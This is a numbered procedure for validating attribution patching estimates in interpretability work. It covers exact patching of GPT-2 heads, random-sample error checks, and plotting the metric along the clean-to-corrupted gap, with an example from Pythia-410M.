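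1. **Check the set-up.** Replace one head's activation with its own clean value and confirm that the metric doesn't change. Then move the head 1% of the way to its corrupted value. The change should be close to 1% of the attribution patching estimate. If a much smaller step doesn't agree either, the gradient and the patch probably describe different interventions.

2. **Patch everything if the set is small.** GPT-2 has 144 heads, so exact results take 144 forward passes and no correction is necessary. The remaining steps are for larger sets, such as its 36,864 neurons at one position.

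3. **Rank the components.** Run attribution patching with the clean gradient. Measure neurons after their activation function, and recompute the softmax when patching queries or keys.

4. **Patch two groups exactly.** One group contains the largest estimates, and the other is a random sample spread across the rest of the ranking. The sample shows how large the typical error is and whether most errors have the same sign. If they do, add the sample's median error to the unmeasured estimates.

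5. **Look for missed components.** Patch random subsets of the rest together. Also rank the components by the average of the clean and corrupted gradients, and exactly patch any that newly appear near the top. The average estimates a different effect, so use it only to choose candidates.

6. **Plot the metric along the gap.** Do this for important components whose estimate and exact effect disagree. Set the activation to a + tδ for *t* = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, recomputing the later layers each time. The two ends are already known, so this takes nine more forward passes. Draw a straight line from the clean metric with slope Δ̂. Its distance from the curve at *t* = 1 is the error.

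7. **Read the shape of the curve.** A steady bend means that one second-order step should describe the error well. If the curve levels off, one step may overshoot, as it did in Pythia-410M. A flat stretch followed by a jump suggests a plateau, and more points around the jump will show how abrupt it is. If the curve leaves the straight line immediately, add points close to *t* = 0 to distinguish a sharp bend from a faulty gradient.

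8. **Keep the exact value.** The plot explains why the estimate failed, but the exact patch already gives the component's effect. Record which of the other values are estimates, together with the typical error from the random sample.
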